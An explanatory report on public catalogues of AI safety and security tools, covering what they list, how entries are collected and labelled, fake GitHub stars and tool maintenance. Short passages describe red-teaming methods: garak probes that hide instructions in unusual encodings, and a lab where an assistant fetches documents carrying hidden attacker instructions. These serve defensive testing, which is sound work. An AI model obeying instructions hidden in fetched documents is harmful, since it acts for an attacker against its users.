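# Catalogues of vetted AI safety, security and trust tools: how they work and whether they change developer practice

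## What a catalogue of AI safety tools contains

Developers of AI systems need to find out how those systems behave, stop harmful output before it reaches anyone, and keep records that someone can check later. Companies, universities and governments have made hundreds of tools for this work. A catalogue of AI safety tools is a public, searchable list of them, and the organisation that keeps the list decides which tools to include and how to describe them. Each tool's entry is called a listing, which does not mean that anyone has tested the tool or recommends it.

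The largest catalogue is the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, published a framework for comparing such tools, *Tools for trustworthy AI*, and then built a public database on it. The database held 938 entries on 17 July 2025, according to *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools, Mark Frameworks* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2026). RAND's 2024 survey, *Examining the landscape of tools for trustworthy AI*, covered only the UK and the US and found just over 230 tools.

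The OECD's catalogue lists 938 tools, but not all of them are safety software. A tool can be almost anything that helps make AI more trustworthy, from program code to staff workshops. The OECD considers a system trustworthy if it respects the organisation's AI principles, which cover individual rights and democratic values as well as safety.

### The main catalogues

Four catalogues matter most here, along with a fifth that is still a plan:

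- The OECD runs its catalogue for AI practitioners and policymakers in any country, with partners that include the European Commission and the US standards agency NIST.
- DSIT's *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques*, from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, collects case studies of tools and methods in use, for people who design, develop, deploy or buy AI systems.
- OWASP's *AI Security Solutions Landscape For LLM and Gen AI Apps Q2 2026* (2026), the work of a non-profit foundation for software security, maps free and commercial security products for developers and security teams.
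- ROOST, a non-profit that builds free safety software for online platforms large and small, keeps a list for them under the name *awesome-safety-tools*.
- The Trusted AI Commons is to be a voluntary pool of tools, tests and good practice that any country can adapt, as the New Delhi summit declaration, which India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published, describes it.

The catalogues differ in size and form. The UK Portfolio is small, with 75 techniques shown in *Document type*, a page of the British government's website index. OWASP publishes separate editions for language models, AI agents and red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses). OWASP's *AI Security Solutions Initiative* also maintains an online directory.

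The catalogues are also linked. DSIT refers readers looking for tools to the OECD, and the OECD names the Portfolio as a partner. In February 2026 the OECD, ROOST, the software non-profit Mozilla and others jointly called for open-source tools for both the OECD catalogue and the future Commons. A tool's listings in two catalogues may therefore come from a single submission, so they should not count as two independent judgements.

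### The kinds of tool

The OECD sorts its entries into technical tools (software and tests), procedural tools (guidelines and processes) and educational tools (training and awareness material). A finer division helps because these categories are broad. For example, "technical" covers both a program that attacks a chatbot and a program that blocks such attacks.

An evaluation tool measures how a model or AI system behaves. One example is Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's free software for testing large language models. A developer chooses a set of questions or tasks, a model to test and a scoring method, such as having a second model mark the first one's answers. Inspect then runs the test and displays the results. The institute also supplies more than 200 ready-made tests.

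A vulnerability scanner is a narrower kind of evaluation tool that tries to make the model fail. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* runs a library of "probes", each a family of prompts meant to trigger a failure. One probe hides an instruction in an unusual text encoding. Another asks for code to see whether the model recommends software packages that do not exist. The 2024 version of garak collected ten replies to each prompt by default, because a model that behaves well once may not do so the next time. A "detector" then checks each reply for the failure. The developer gets a failure rate for each probe and a log of the attempts that made the model fail.

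Guardrails screen what goes into or comes out of a model while a system is in use, and block or flag some of it. OpenGuardrails, which the OECD added to its catalogue in November 2026, is a shared protocol for this screening. Each time an application calls a model, it sends the request and the reply to a separate program, which passes them to detectors and returns a verdict. Detectors from different suppliers use the same connection, so a company can change suppliers without rebuilding its application.

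Monitoring tools record what a running system does. Xsoft comply, a Korean product in the same catalogue, logs model calls, decisions and human reviews to help companies meet the record-keeping duties in Korea's AI Basic Act. It links the records together so that later tampering can be detected. The listing describes it as an early-stage product that does not certify compliance.

Other listings contain little or no software. Some are documentation templates, such as the AI System Inventory from Ireland's AI Assurance Institute, which has one record for each AI system, listing the system's purpose, its provider, the people accountable for it and a first estimate of its risk class under the EU's AI Act. Others are checklists, such as one for companies in Qatar that has 13 points, covering topics such as contracts with AI suppliers and data breaches, and cites the article of law behind each.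 There is also training material, such as an online introduction to AI assurance made by DSIT and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. AI assurance means measuring whether an AI system meets rules or standards and telling others the result.

Papademas and colleagues found that training is the rarest of the OECD's three categories. When they counted listings by objective, transparency was the most common, followed by fairness and robustness, and few tools were for security. They used the OECD's labels without rechecking them, so any labelling errors carry over into their counts. Security tools may now be more common. At least six of twenty listings that the OECD uploaded between 12 October and 12 November 2026 concern attacks on AI systems or protection from them, but one month of listings is too little to establish a trend.

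### Safety, security, and "trust and safety"

Catalogues mix tools for three different jobs, and a tool that does one of them well may be useless for the others.

Safety, in the narrow sense, concerns how a model behaves when nobody is attacking it. The OECD's account of a panel at the New Delhi summit gives the example of a system that offers biased medical advice or invents legal precedents, which is unsafe to use even though nobody has hacked it. EduFair-Bench, a Swiss entry in the OECD catalogue, tests for this kind of failure. An AI tutor takes a simulated student through problems in maths, physics and chemistry. The test varies the student's gender, first language and social background, and measures whether the quality of the teaching changes.

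Security tools address deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave. Another OECD listing, the Indirect Prompt Injection Lab, contains a mock customer-support assistant that fetches documents in which an attacker has hidden instructions. The lab runs five attacks on three models, first with no defence and then with each of four defences. A script reads the logs and separates cases where the assistant only attempted something harmful from cases where the harm occurred.

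Online platforms use the term "trust and safety" for moderation, the work of finding and dealing with harmful posts and accounts. When ROOST (2025) announced its first two products, it described this work as detecting, triaging and responding to harmful content. A typical tool is hash matching, which need not involve AI. The platform computes a short fingerprint of every image that users upload and compares it with the fingerprints of known abuse images.

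ROOST's list mixes tools for these different jobs. It includes hash matchers and SpamAssassin, an email spam filter, alongside garak and PyRIT, Microsoft's software for attacking AI models. Some tools belong in more than one category. Meta's Llama Guard detects harm in text conversations, which could mean a user's messages or a chatbot's replies. NVIDIA presents garak as a security scanner, yet some of its probes look for made-up facts, which a model can produce without an attacker. So a developer cannot tell from a catalogue's total how many tools address a particular problem, and a claim that a tool "improves safety" means little until someone says which kind of safety.

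### What a catalogue is not

Four neighbouring things look much like a catalogue of tools, and confusing them leads to wrong conclusions about what a listing is worth.

A catalogue of tools is closer to practice than a list of risks or mitigations, because its entries are things a developer can use rather than ideas. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations*, for example, is a database of 2,206 measures for reducing risks, drawn from 47 documents. "Attack the model before release" would be a mitigation, and garak is a tool for doing it. The initiative warns that its database reflects what authors propose and does not show which measures organisations use or how well they work. The same warning applies to a catalogue of tools.

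DSIT defines certification as a process in which an independent body attests that a product, service, organisation or person has been tested against objective standards and has met them. The OECD makes no such attestation about the tools it lists. It states in a disclaimer that they are "not vetted or endorsed" by the organisation or its member countries, and DSIT and ROOST attach similar notices to their lists. Companies do not always mention this. When the OECD accepted several products from Holistic AI, a firm that sells AI audits, the firm announced them as "approved tools". Catalogues can also list certification schemes. Of the 938 entries that Papademas and colleagues counted, 24 were trust or quality marks.

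A package registry stores and delivers software. Python programmers install most of their software from a registry called PyPI, which includes Inspect. The OECD's *Inspect* listing describes the same software, but a developer can install it from PyPI without having heard of the OECD. This makes a catalogue's effect hard to measure, because a registry's download counts don't show what prompted the downloads, and a catalogue's page visits don't show whether any visitor installed the tool.

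These catalogues are hard to separate from vendor directories because parts of them also help buyers find sellers. The OECD's *AI red team service* listing describes a service that customers can hire, and OWASP's landscape includes commercial products by design. The OWASP project also gets some of its money from the industry it covers. OWASP (2026) welcomed F5 as a sponsor after F5 had bought the AI security firm Calypso AI, a former sponsor. OWASP describes the landscape as peer-reviewed, and sponsorship alone doesn't prove bias, but the funding is relevant to anyone choosing a product from it.

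### From a listing to a safer system

The hope behind every catalogue is that AI systems will end up safer. For that to happen through a listing, a whole series of things has to go right:

1. A catalogue lists the tool.
2. A developer sees the listing.
3. The developer trusts it enough to spend time on the tool.
4. The developer tries the tool.
5. The team builds it into its regular work.
6. The team keeps using it after the first enthusiasm has passed.
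7. The system becomes safer as a result.

Here, "adoption" means a team's continued use of a tool (steps 5 and 6). "Effectiveness" refers to the last step, which is whether using the tool produces the intended change, such as fewer harmful outputs.

Losses at each stage compound. Suppose, for illustration, that half the teams at each stage go on to the next. Of 1,000 teams that could use a tool, 500 see its listing, 250 trust it and 125 try it. About 62 build it into their work, 31 keep it and 16 end up with a safer system. The real proportions could be much higher or lower, and they surely differ from tool to tool.

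Success at one link in the chain is no evidence of success at the next. A page may have many visitors and send none of them to the software. A team can run garak once, read the failure rates and fix nothing. Another team may leave a guardrail on for years while it misses the attacks that matter, and may become less careful because it is there. Success at a later link is no evidence of success at an earlier one either, since a tool can do very well in tests and have no users. The order can also vary. If a guardrail is on by default, a team may be using it before anyone there has seen a listing or formed an opinion of it.

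Counting the tools in a catalogue is easier than finding evidence that they make systems safer. RAND found only limited evidence that anyone had formally assessed the tools, and it urged policymakers to encourage such assessment and to collect users' experiences systematically. The OECD catalogue accepts accounts of these experiences as "use cases", in which users describe how they got on with a listed tool. A use case can show that somebody tried a tool and what they thought of it. To show that the tool made the system safer, the user would also have to know how the system would have behaved without it.

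## The problems catalogues are meant to solve

Catalogues of AI safety tools are usually meant to solve four problems. Developers struggle to find tools and to tell good ones from bad ones before using them. Teams spend months building things that already exist. Small firms and poorer countries lack the safety staff and in-house software of a large technology company. A catalogue helps somewhat with all four, but it helps a developer searching for a tool far more than a ministry with nobody to run one.

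### Finding a tool

Safety tools come from many sources. A university group publishes code with a paper, a chip company releases its scanner, or a government institute shares software it wrote for its own tests. A developer who doesn't know the specialist terms may never find a relevant tool. For example, someone worried about hidden instructions in a document has to learn that specialists call this "indirect prompt injection". A catalogue puts the tools in one place and sorts them by purpose, so developers can look for tools by the problem they want to solve.

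*Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (Singh and Ravindran, 2026) discusses the Trusted AI Commons, a plan that rests largely on this argument. Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian university IIT Madras, chaired the summit working group that proposed it. He told his interviewer, Nidhi Singh of the think tank Carnegie India, that people had made only isolated efforts to build tests and identify good practice for places with little money or data. The Commons would collect that work in one repository.

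That is plausible, but the evidence comes mostly from people who run or plan catalogues, and they have an obvious reason to think the problem is finding tools. A catalogue also helps only those who search it, and a team that has never thought of its chatbot's bias as measurable will not search for a bias test. Once a catalogue holds 938 entries, searching it takes a lot of work, and filters make this easier only if the entries are well labelled.

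A catalogue also can't help developers find tools that don't exist. Abhishek Singh of India's national AI programme spoke at the launch of a research network on AI safety in the Global South (roughly, the world's developing countries). According to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network*, he saw broad agreement that AI should be safe and trusted, and thought the hard part was developing the technical tools and benchmarks (standard tests) to deal with the risks.

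### Judging a tool before using it

Economists call a product an experience good if buyers can judge it only by using it, like a restaurant meal. Safety tools are often harder to judge, because even using one may not show whether it works. If a scanner finds nothing wrong with a chatbot, the chatbot may be sound or the scanner may be weak. To tell which, the developer would already need to know what failures the chatbot has, which is what the scanner was supposed to find.

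A catalogue can help developers judge a tool by listing who made it, its licence, when its makers last updated it, and whether anyone has published test results. If every entry gives the same details in the same order, a developer can compare several tools in an afternoon. Open-source tools, whose code anyone may read and reuse, are even easier to judge because a team can test one on its own system without paying or signing anything. But testing takes skill, and the teams that most need guidance are often the least skilled.

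But these clues can't replace testing a tool, and whoever runs the catalogue may not have tested it. When a government department or an international body lists a tool, it lends the tool some of its reputation, even if it doesn't mean to, and a disclaimer probably doesn't fully undo that. A catalogue of untested tools could therefore make the problem worse by making weak tools look trustworthy.

### Building the same thing twice

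Companies that build their own version of an existing tool spend engineers' time duplicating it, and their results can't be compared with anyone else's. If two firms each write a private test for bias, a score of 80 on one has no relation to a score of 80 on the other.

In *What the India AI Summit Leader's Declaration Means*, Chandrasekhar and Ávila (2026) cite an estimate that firms would have to spend 3.5 times as much on software as they do now if open-source software did not exist. This gives some sense of what is lost when teams don't share their work, although safety tools are a tiny part of all that software and the estimate concerns the value of having shared code rather than a list of it.

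Ravindran's example of sharing that works is MLCommons, an organisation that leading AI companies fund to maintain common benchmarks and test suites. It is now working on tests for languages that existing ones neglect. A catalogue is a much simpler arrangement. A team can learn from it, before writing any code, that somebody has already built the tool they need. But a catalogue can't make the tool fit the team's data, language or licence terms, or keep it in working order. Reviving an abandoned program may take more work than writing a new one. Chandrasekhar and Ávila point out that much of the open-source software behind modern AI depends on unpaid work, and they want governments to pay for maintenance, as Germany does on a small scale through its Sovereign Tech Agency.

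Some duplication is also useful. Two independently written scanners are likely to catch different failures, whereas an industry that relies on one scanner misses whatever that scanner misses. Duplication is wasteful when developers rebuild a tool because they don't know it exists, and a catalogue is quite a good way to prevent that.

### Doing without a large company's resources

ROOST was created to address the gap in safety tools between large technology companies and everyone else. According to Mozilla's *ROOST*, which marked the organisation's launch at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, many startups, non-profits and governments are trying to use AI responsibly but lack even the basic safety tools that large companies have. This puts their users at risk and slows the organisations down. Mozilla is not a neutral source, since it gave a small grant to the Columbia University research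 that grew into ROOST, but the claim is plausible. A company of ten people can't employ engineers, as a large platform can, to find images of child abuse in its users' uploads or its models' training data.

ROOST's founders did not think a list would close this gap. The organisation builds and maintains software components that others can combine, and it offers technical experts to help install them. It also lists other people's tools, but this is a minor part of its work.

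The gap is wider for poorer countries. Ravindran says people lack both an understanding of what safety means in the Global South and the tools, data and benchmarks to test AI systems for use there. Governments in these countries hope to use AI in basic health care, schooling and public services, so a failure could affect people who have no other service to turn to. *India AI Summit*, a commentary from the Centre for Public Policy Research (CPPR) in Kochi, gives the example of Nigeria or Tanzania using a shared benchmark to check whether an AI system for government procurement is fair. CPPR calls this "a real capacity gain", which it would be if officials had staff to run the benchmark and interpret the results.

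Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) observe in *For People, Planet, and Progress* that evaluating AI models can be so expensive that often only large technology firms and state-backed institutes do it. Free software removes one cost, but someone still has to pay for the computing and for a specialist who can recognise a bad result. The test must also suit the place where the model is used. An English-language benchmark reveals little about a health assistant that answers in Swahili, even if the benchmark is listed in a catalogue.

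The Global South research network is trying to develop some of the missing resources. Digital Watch lists five projects, including multilingual benchmarks, guidelines for buying AI systems and an evaluation of health information systems. If these projects succeed, catalogues will have something more useful to list.

### The Trusted AI Commons

The Trusted AI Commons began as a plan to address nearly all of these problems. In December 2025 the summit's working group on safe and trusted AI held a meeting in Chennai, IIT Madras' *Conclave on Safe and Trusted AI* (2025), whose agenda included the need for a shared repository. The organisers called the repository the AI Safety Commons and thought it might hold datasets and benchmarks, tools, good practice and governance protocols, with a focus on the Global South.

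By February the name had changed, and the new one matches the language of the New Delhi Declaration, which refers to "secure and trusted" AI. Singh and colleagues note that the declaration does not contain the word "safety", which appears 15 times in the declaration from the first summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023.

The declaration published by India's Ministry of External Affairs commits its signatories to little. They "recognize the development of the voluntary and non-binding Trusted AI Commons", but none of them promised to pay for it, contribute to it or use what it offers. This probably helps explain the broad support from ninety countries, including the United States, China and Russia, along with the EU and a UN agricultural fund. The same working group also wrote governance guidance, and Ravindran said almost none of the guidance's supporters would have signed a prescriptive version.

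IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes*, the official list of the summit's results, includes a "Framework for the Trusted AI Commons". According to CPPR's summary, the Commons is to be an open, federated repository, which normally means that contributors keep control of their own material and the central site connects it. It would hold benchmarks, evaluation tools, red-teaming frameworks, audit instruments and methods for reducing bias. India would host a small secretariat, an informal steering group would meet twice a year, and volunteers would supply the contents. Countries could use what suited them, with no duty to comply and no liability for not complying. CPPR counts 22 countries and UNICEF as endorsers, but not the United States. Singh gives the same number of countries for the governance guidance, so either the same countries endorsed both documents or someone has confused the two.

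On 17 February, during the summit, the OECD held a panel in New Delhi with Mozilla, ROOST, the French model developer Mistral AI, the UK AI Security Institute and the summit itself. Together they put out a call for open-source tools that assess, measure or monitor the safety, security and trustworthiness of AI, because many existing tools are proprietary or demand a lot of expertise. They compared the moment to the early days of personal computing, when free antivirus software let people with no technical training use a computer with some confidence. The comparison slightly overstates how easy AI tools are to use, since antivirus software mostly runs on its own once installed, while someone has to interpret the score from a bias test and act on it.

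Developers had six weeks, until 31 March, to respond. In return, the partners offered a place in the OECD catalogue, publicity and a chance to shape the Commons, but no money. The OECD does not appear to have published how many tools developers submitted, which it selected or whether any went on to the Commons, so it is hard to tell whether the call found tools the catalogue would otherwise have missed.

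Ravindran's interview, which Carnegie India released on 19 June 2026, gives the clearest account of what happened next. He said the Commons had not attracted enough money for development work, so it would start as a repository that makes existing work more visible, in the hope that more people would use it. His colleagues had begun to gather material, India was to host the site, and the OECD had agreed to highlight the Commons' resources in its own collection. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and NVIDIA had supported the idea, he said, although the working group had no company members. He said an announcement would come "soon", but none seems to have followed by early December 2026, more than nine months after the declaration.

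Ravindran's main complaint was that the Global South lacks suitable tools and tests, which a repository of existing work can't supply. His sensible answer is that the repository comes first, and once people find it useful, it will show where the gaps are so that research money can go there. That might work, but it depends on funders later supporting a project they did not fund at the start, and on the repository surviving until they do.

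Even a simple list may not last. Singh and colleagues discuss the risks for a sister project from the same summit, the Global AI Impact Commons, which collects examples of AI systems that have brought measurable benefits. Somebody has to verify new submissions and update old entries, and without a permanent institution and stable funding the collection could become an unreliable archive. The same risks apply to a collection of safety tools, which go out of date faster than success stories do. Chandrasekhar and Ávila object more fundamentally that an open repository is a commons only if the communities that contribute to it have a say in how it develops and get something back. A steering group that meets twice a year might give contributors that say, depending on who sits on it.

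### Reading the gaps

Ravindran's plan relies on a repository to show which tools are missing. Papademas and colleagues tried something similar with the OECD's 938 entries. They counted the entries for each objective by type of tool, and for the 24 trust and quality marks they also recorded the stage of development, the intended users and the skills required.

The catalogue had few tools for security, environmental sustainability or explainability, although transparency was its best-served objective. A developer can make a system more transparent by publishing a document about its training data. Making it explainable requires showing people why it reached a particular decision, which for a large model may be an open research problem. Procedural tools had the same shortages, so a team without software for explaining its model would not find many checklists for doing so either.

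Most of the trust marks applied to testing a finished system or monitoring one in use, and few covered planning or data collection. A developer who relied on them would get most of the guidance after making the decisions that are hardest to reverse.

Papademas and colleagues suggest that toolmakers have focused on areas where measurement is easier and where regulators and the public are applying pressure, as they are on bias. Explaining or securing a system often takes custom work that is hard to package for general use. If that is right, another call for submissions won't fill these gaps, because the missing tools haven't been built.

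The OECD's low count of security tools may instead reflect how its catalogue is compiled. A catalogue contains what people submit or its keepers find, minus what the keepers reject. Papademas and colleagues say that the OECD's scope, its criteria and possible selection bias limit their results. This looks like a serious problem for security, because OWASP fills whole editions of its landscape with security products for AI, so the field clearly has many more of them than the OECD's count suggests. Their makers may simply have preferred to advertise where security teams look. A funder who relied on the OECD's numbers could pay for tools that already exist.

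The number of tools in a category is a poor guide to whether developers need more. One excellent tool for explaining models might serve most developers, and fifty fairness tools might all leave out the same group of people. Finding a real gap means asking developers what they tried to do and could not, then checking several catalogues before concluding that no tool exists.

### Whether tools are the bottleneck

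In the week of the summit, Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups, questioned the emphasis on tools. Its *Prioritizing AI Assurance and Civil Society Engagement Following India’s AI Impact Summit* accepts that every country needs technical means of governing AI, but argues that governing it takes "more than narrow technical tools". It compares the problem to buying a new house. The buyer can't inspect the foundations, so trust in the house depends on a system of building codes, licences for contractors and crane operators, and rules about which materials count as construction grade.

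On this account, AI assurance needs standards to judge a system against, tools and processes for judging it, and experts to do the judging. Most of what a catalogue lists falls under tools and processes. Partnership on AI finds the rest weak. AI assessors have no clear career path, code of conduct or system of accreditation. Few customers demand an independent check, and companies have little incentive to let outsiders see their models and documents. An auditor who knew how to use every tool in the OECD's catalogue still couldn't examine a company's training data if the company declined to share it.

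Defenders of the Commons do not seem to have answered this directly, but they could fairly reply that nobody claimed a repository would supply assurance by itself. The working group published governance guidance alongside it, and the OECD's catalogue also covers standards, training and certification schemes, though training is scarce. A country can use a free benchmark this year, while professions and building codes take decades to develop. CPPR makes roughly this case when it says the Commons is valuable because it makes governance possible where there would otherwise be none.

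Both sides agree that tools are necessary, but they disagree about what keeps people from testing AI systems. A good catalogue will help a ministry that wants to test a system but has no suitable test. It makes no difference if nobody requires the ministry to test anything, or if the supplier refuses access. CPPR also sees this difficulty, and warns that a repository with no binding agreement to audit systems in use may fail to produce AI that people trust.

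## How entries are collected, described and removed

A tool can enter the OECD's catalogue in three ways: somebody submits it, the OECD's software collects it from the code-sharing site GitHub, or a partner organisation supplies it in a batch. Other catalogues depend on companies, experts or volunteers for their entries. How a catalogue collects entries largely determines which tools a developer will find there. Most catalogues have clearer rules for adding entries than for removing them.

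### How the OECD fills its catalogue

Anyone can submit tools, ways of measuring trustworthiness and accounts of users' experiences through the OECD's open call, *Contribute your tools and metrics to our catalogue*. People can submit their own tools or other people's, and OECD staff check submissions.

Open submission suits people with something to sell or promote. Holistic AI got four of its own products into the catalogue: two kinds of audit, a set of guides and a free software library. An academic who has published a tool and moved on has less reason to submit it. But open submission also brings in small, little-known tools. The catalogue probably got two of its November 2026 entries this way, a bias checker for beginners and an unofficial checklist of OWASP's ten main risks for AI agents.

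In the automatic route, the OECD's software retrieves GitHub repositories that concern AI, classifies them and submits the popular ones to the catalogue as technical tools. A repository holds a project's code and a record of every change. Users can "star" a repository to bookmark it or show approval, and "fork" it to make their own copy. Most of the catalogue's technical tools are popular AI projects from GitHub.

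The OECD's FAQ gives two thresholds for how popular a project must be to enter automatically, so the actual requirement is unclear. One passage puts the cut-off at the 99th percentile for stars and forks, and another puts it at the 90th percentile for each of the OECD's AI principles. If 2,000 projects come under one principle, the 99th percentile admits 20 of them and the 90th admits 200. A tool ranked 150th would enter automatically if the cut-off were the 90th percentile, but somebody would have to submit it by hand if it were the 99th. The OECD may have relaxed the rule and forgotten to correct the older passage.

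Either percentile could be strict or lenient, depending on which projects the OECD ranks. GitHub has many student exercises and abandoned experiments with no stars. If the OECD counts those, a tool could reach the top 10% with very few stars.

ChatGPT then labels each project with the principles it serves, its purpose, its intended users and the stage of an AI system's life at which it is useful. The OECD says a review follows, but it does not appear to have published how often reviewers correct the labels.

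Partners supply a third group of entries. Khullar's *AI Standards Hub makes its AI standards available on the OECD Catalogue* describes how the Hub, a British project led by the Alan Turing Institute, adds technical standards from its own database. The Hub sends only published standards that focus on AI, leaving out drafts and general standards for cybersecurity or software. This keeps the catalogue focused, but a company preparing for a standard due next year will have to look for it elsewhere.

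Twice a year the OECD, with help from business, trade union and civil society groups, encourages organisations to add new entries and update old ones. It says it will remove any "initiative" that goes two years without an update, but does not explain whether the maker has to update the entry or the tool itself. If updating the entry is enough, a company could keep an abandoned program in the catalogue by rewording its description. If the tool has to change, the OECD would remove a sound checklist that needs no revision.

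### Companies, experts and volunteers

DSIT builds the UK Portfolio from case studies that organisations send in. The original submission form, *AI Assurance case studies*, came from techUK, a technology trade association that worked with the government on the project. Organisations used it to describe a technique, explain why they chose it and set out its main benefits and limitations, in no more than 200 words each. Officials then sifted the answers by relevance to AI assurance and to the government's proposed principles for regulating AI. The Portfolio opened in 2023 with 14 case studies, according to *AI assurance portfolio of techniques published by CDEI*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon. It has since grown to 75.

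A case study can show how a technique fitted into an organisation's work, which a product description rarely does. But firms that sell assurance have the most reason to write one. Three of the ten example pages in *Document type* come from one company, FairNow. A volunteer project may have no customer to write about, and few firms will willingly describe a technique that failed.

OWASP takes entries for its landscape from vendors and open-source projects through a form, which its reviewers check for accuracy. They reject descriptions that mention competing products, which keeps out the most blatant advertising. Statistics about open-source projects are optional, so a project can be listed without evidence that anyone uses it. The form works well for companies with staff to handle it. The landscape sorts products by stage of development and by the security risks they address. This works well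 for a security team that knows what it needs, but a tool that tests a tutoring system for bias doesn't obviously fit.

*The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet* (Longpre, Biderman and colleagues, 2024) lists more than 250 tools and resources for people who build foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other AI products run. It is mainly for small and medium-sized teams. The contributors divided the work by stage of development and type of data (text, images or speech), and experts in each area chose the tools. They considered each tool's popularity, usefulness and quality of documentation. They also included useful resources that had received too little attention, such as catalogues of training data for less widely used languages.

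An automatic filter can't make that last kind of exception, because a popularity threshold excludes neglected tools. But this selection depends on what 23 people knew and liked. Longpre and colleagues call their criteria subjective and incomplete. They date the collection to March 2024, which is old for this field, although they invited others to add to it. The Alan Turing Institute's *Technique Evaluation* sets out criteria for another expert-made database. To qualify, a technique must produce something tangible, such as a measurement or a report, that can serve as evidence about an AI system.

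ROOST relies on its community to suggest additions to *awesome-safety-tools*. Anyone with a GitHub account can propose a change through a "pull request", a suggested edit that the list's maintainers accept or decline in public. The process is quick and leaves a record of who suggested what. It also favours tools with public code and people who already use GitHub, so a training course or a purchasing guide is unlikely to appear. The list does include some closed services, such as Google's free system for detecting child abuse images, which it marks as not open source.

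### What stars measure

The OECD uses GitHub stars, which anyone can buy, to choose many of its technical tools. Sellers usually offer stars in batches of 50 or 100. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) looks for signs of this trade in public records of GitHub activity from July 2019 to December 2024.

Their program, StarScout, looked for two patterns. One was an account that starred a single repository and then did almost nothing else, as a throwaway account would. The other was accounts acting together. StarScout searched for groups of at least 50 accounts and ten repositories in which every repository received stars from at least 25 of the accounts within 30 days. This pattern is rare among ordinary users but hard to avoid for a seller who has promised to deliver stars quickly.

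Both patterns can flag innocent people. A newcomer may star one project and lose interest in GitHub, and fake accounts also star famous projects to look normal. The researchers therefore added a stricter test for whole repositories. A repository had to gain more than 50 suspect stars in at least one month, and these had to be more than half of the stars it gained that month. Suspect stars also had to make up more than a tenth of its total. StarScout had found about six million suspected fake stars in 26,254 repositories, and 3.8 million stars in 18,617 repositories remained after the stricter test.

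Two checks suggest that StarScout detects fake stars fairly well, though nobody outside GitHub can prove that a particular star is fake. It found 81% of the 847 repositories in a known malware campaign, and 90% of the repositories it flagged had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample.

Fake stars never made up more than about 1% of a month's stars, but at the peak, in July 2024, nearly 17% of the repositories that gained 50 or more stars in the month had a fake-star campaign. Most of the flagged repositories were probably malware posing as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, and 84% were active for less than ten days. Few of those would last long enough to enter a catalogue of AI tools. But of 580 surviving repositories that the researchers examined, 17% concerned AI, the largest group after spam and phishing. Many of the AI repositories belonged to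 academic papers or to start-ups selling products built on language models.

Buying stars was associated with only a small, brief rise in real stars. A 1% increase in a repository's fake stars was associated with 0.07% more real stars the next month and 0.03% more the month after. After that, the association was slightly negative. A 1% increase in real stars was associated with a 0.36% rise the next month, about five times as much. These are correlations, and He and colleagues point out that an inexperienced maintainer might both buy stars and run a project that people abandon.

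A catalogue could make buying stars more worthwhile. If the cut-off for some principle were 300 stars, a project with 200 real ones could reach it by buying two small batches. The interest from other GitHub users might fade in two months, but the listing could last for two years. Counting forks as well would give limited protection, because some suspect accounts also made forks, and He and colleagues believe that certain sellers offer both. They did not study the OECD's catalogue, and there is no evidence that any tool in it used bought stars to get listed.

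Even genuine stars measure attention. Earlier research cited by He and colleagues found only a modest link between a project's stars and how often people install it. A tool for a few specialist teams may never collect many stars. ROOST's own dashboard for content moderators, Coop, had 56 stars on its GitHub page, but that doesn't mean moderators don't need such a dashboard. A catalogue could instead count how many other projects rely on a tool, which is harder to fake. Of the software packages that He and colleagues linked to fake-star campaigns, 70% had no other package depending on them.

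### Labels and descriptions

Labels strongly affect who finds a tool in a large catalogue. Five of the twenty newest entries in the OECD catalogue displayed a stage of the AI lifecycle, such as "deploy" or "verify & validate", and fifteen displayed none. OpenGuardrails was one of the fifteen, although it screens systems while they are running. Developers who filter by that stage will miss it unless the OECD adds the label. ROOST's list has no filters, but developers can scroll to the heading "AI for Safety" and find OpenGuardrails next to Llama Guard and other guardrails. Scrolling would be impractical in the OECD catalogue, which has 938 entries.

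The UK Portfolio's search page, *AI assurance techniques*, has filters for 18 industries, ten business functions and eleven kinds of assurance, among others. A hospital manager can quickly find what other health organisations have done, although 75 case studies are few for 18 industries. The page is much less helpful to a developer worried about hidden instructions in documents, because the nearest principle, "Safety, security and robustness", covers several jobs that need different tools. It also has no filter for price or licence. OWASP's sorting by security risk suits this developer better, since prompt injection is one of its ten risks.

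A wrong label can do more harm than a missing one. In the OECD's automatic collection, the principle assigned to a project may determine which other projects it has to outrank. If ChatGPT labels a security scanner as a transparency tool, the scanner could compete with different projects for its place, and a developer looking for security tools might never see it.

The descriptions have become easier to compare. In the OECD's *Adversa* entry, a company that sells attack-testing for language models calls its platform "innovative" and promises "the latest hacking technologies". The entries from late 2026 are short and mostly neutral, and some contain useful warnings. The entry for the unofficial OWASP checklist, for example, states that OWASP has not endorsed the checklist. The OECD seems to have started editing the descriptions that toolmakers submit, or writing them itself.

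### Entries that outlive their tools

Software needs regular maintenance because the programs and models it works with keep changing. Coelho, Valente and colleagues (2020), in *Is this GitHub Project Maintained?*, followed 2,927 active projects and found that 16% became unmaintained within a year. If tools in a catalogue lapsed at that rate, about 29% would be unmaintained after two years, when the OECD's removal rule first applies.

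Popular projects probably last longer, which is a reason to filter by stars. *Understanding Abandonment and Slowdown Dynamics in the Maven Ecosystem* (2025) cites two earlier studies that suggest this. In one, more than half of 1,127 repositories became inactive within four years. In the other, which covered only widely used JavaScript packages, developers abandoned 15% within six years.

Safety tools may do worse. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) examined 28 free tools for testing whether models hold up under attack or unusual input. Only five were active. One had been archived, or closed to further changes by its owner, and the other 22 had gone more than 180 days without a change to their code. This is a strict rule, since a stable program may still run well after six months without changes. But the typical inactive project had also never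 closed a user's bug report or accepted a proposed change to its code.

Those 28 tools are not a sample of any catalogue, and nobody seems to have published a count of inactive projects among the OECD's entries. Such a count would not be hard to make. *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?* (2025) sorted 61 fairness tools by level of maintenance, using GitHub data and a model trained on about a thousand other projects. The OECD already collects star and fork counts from GitHub.

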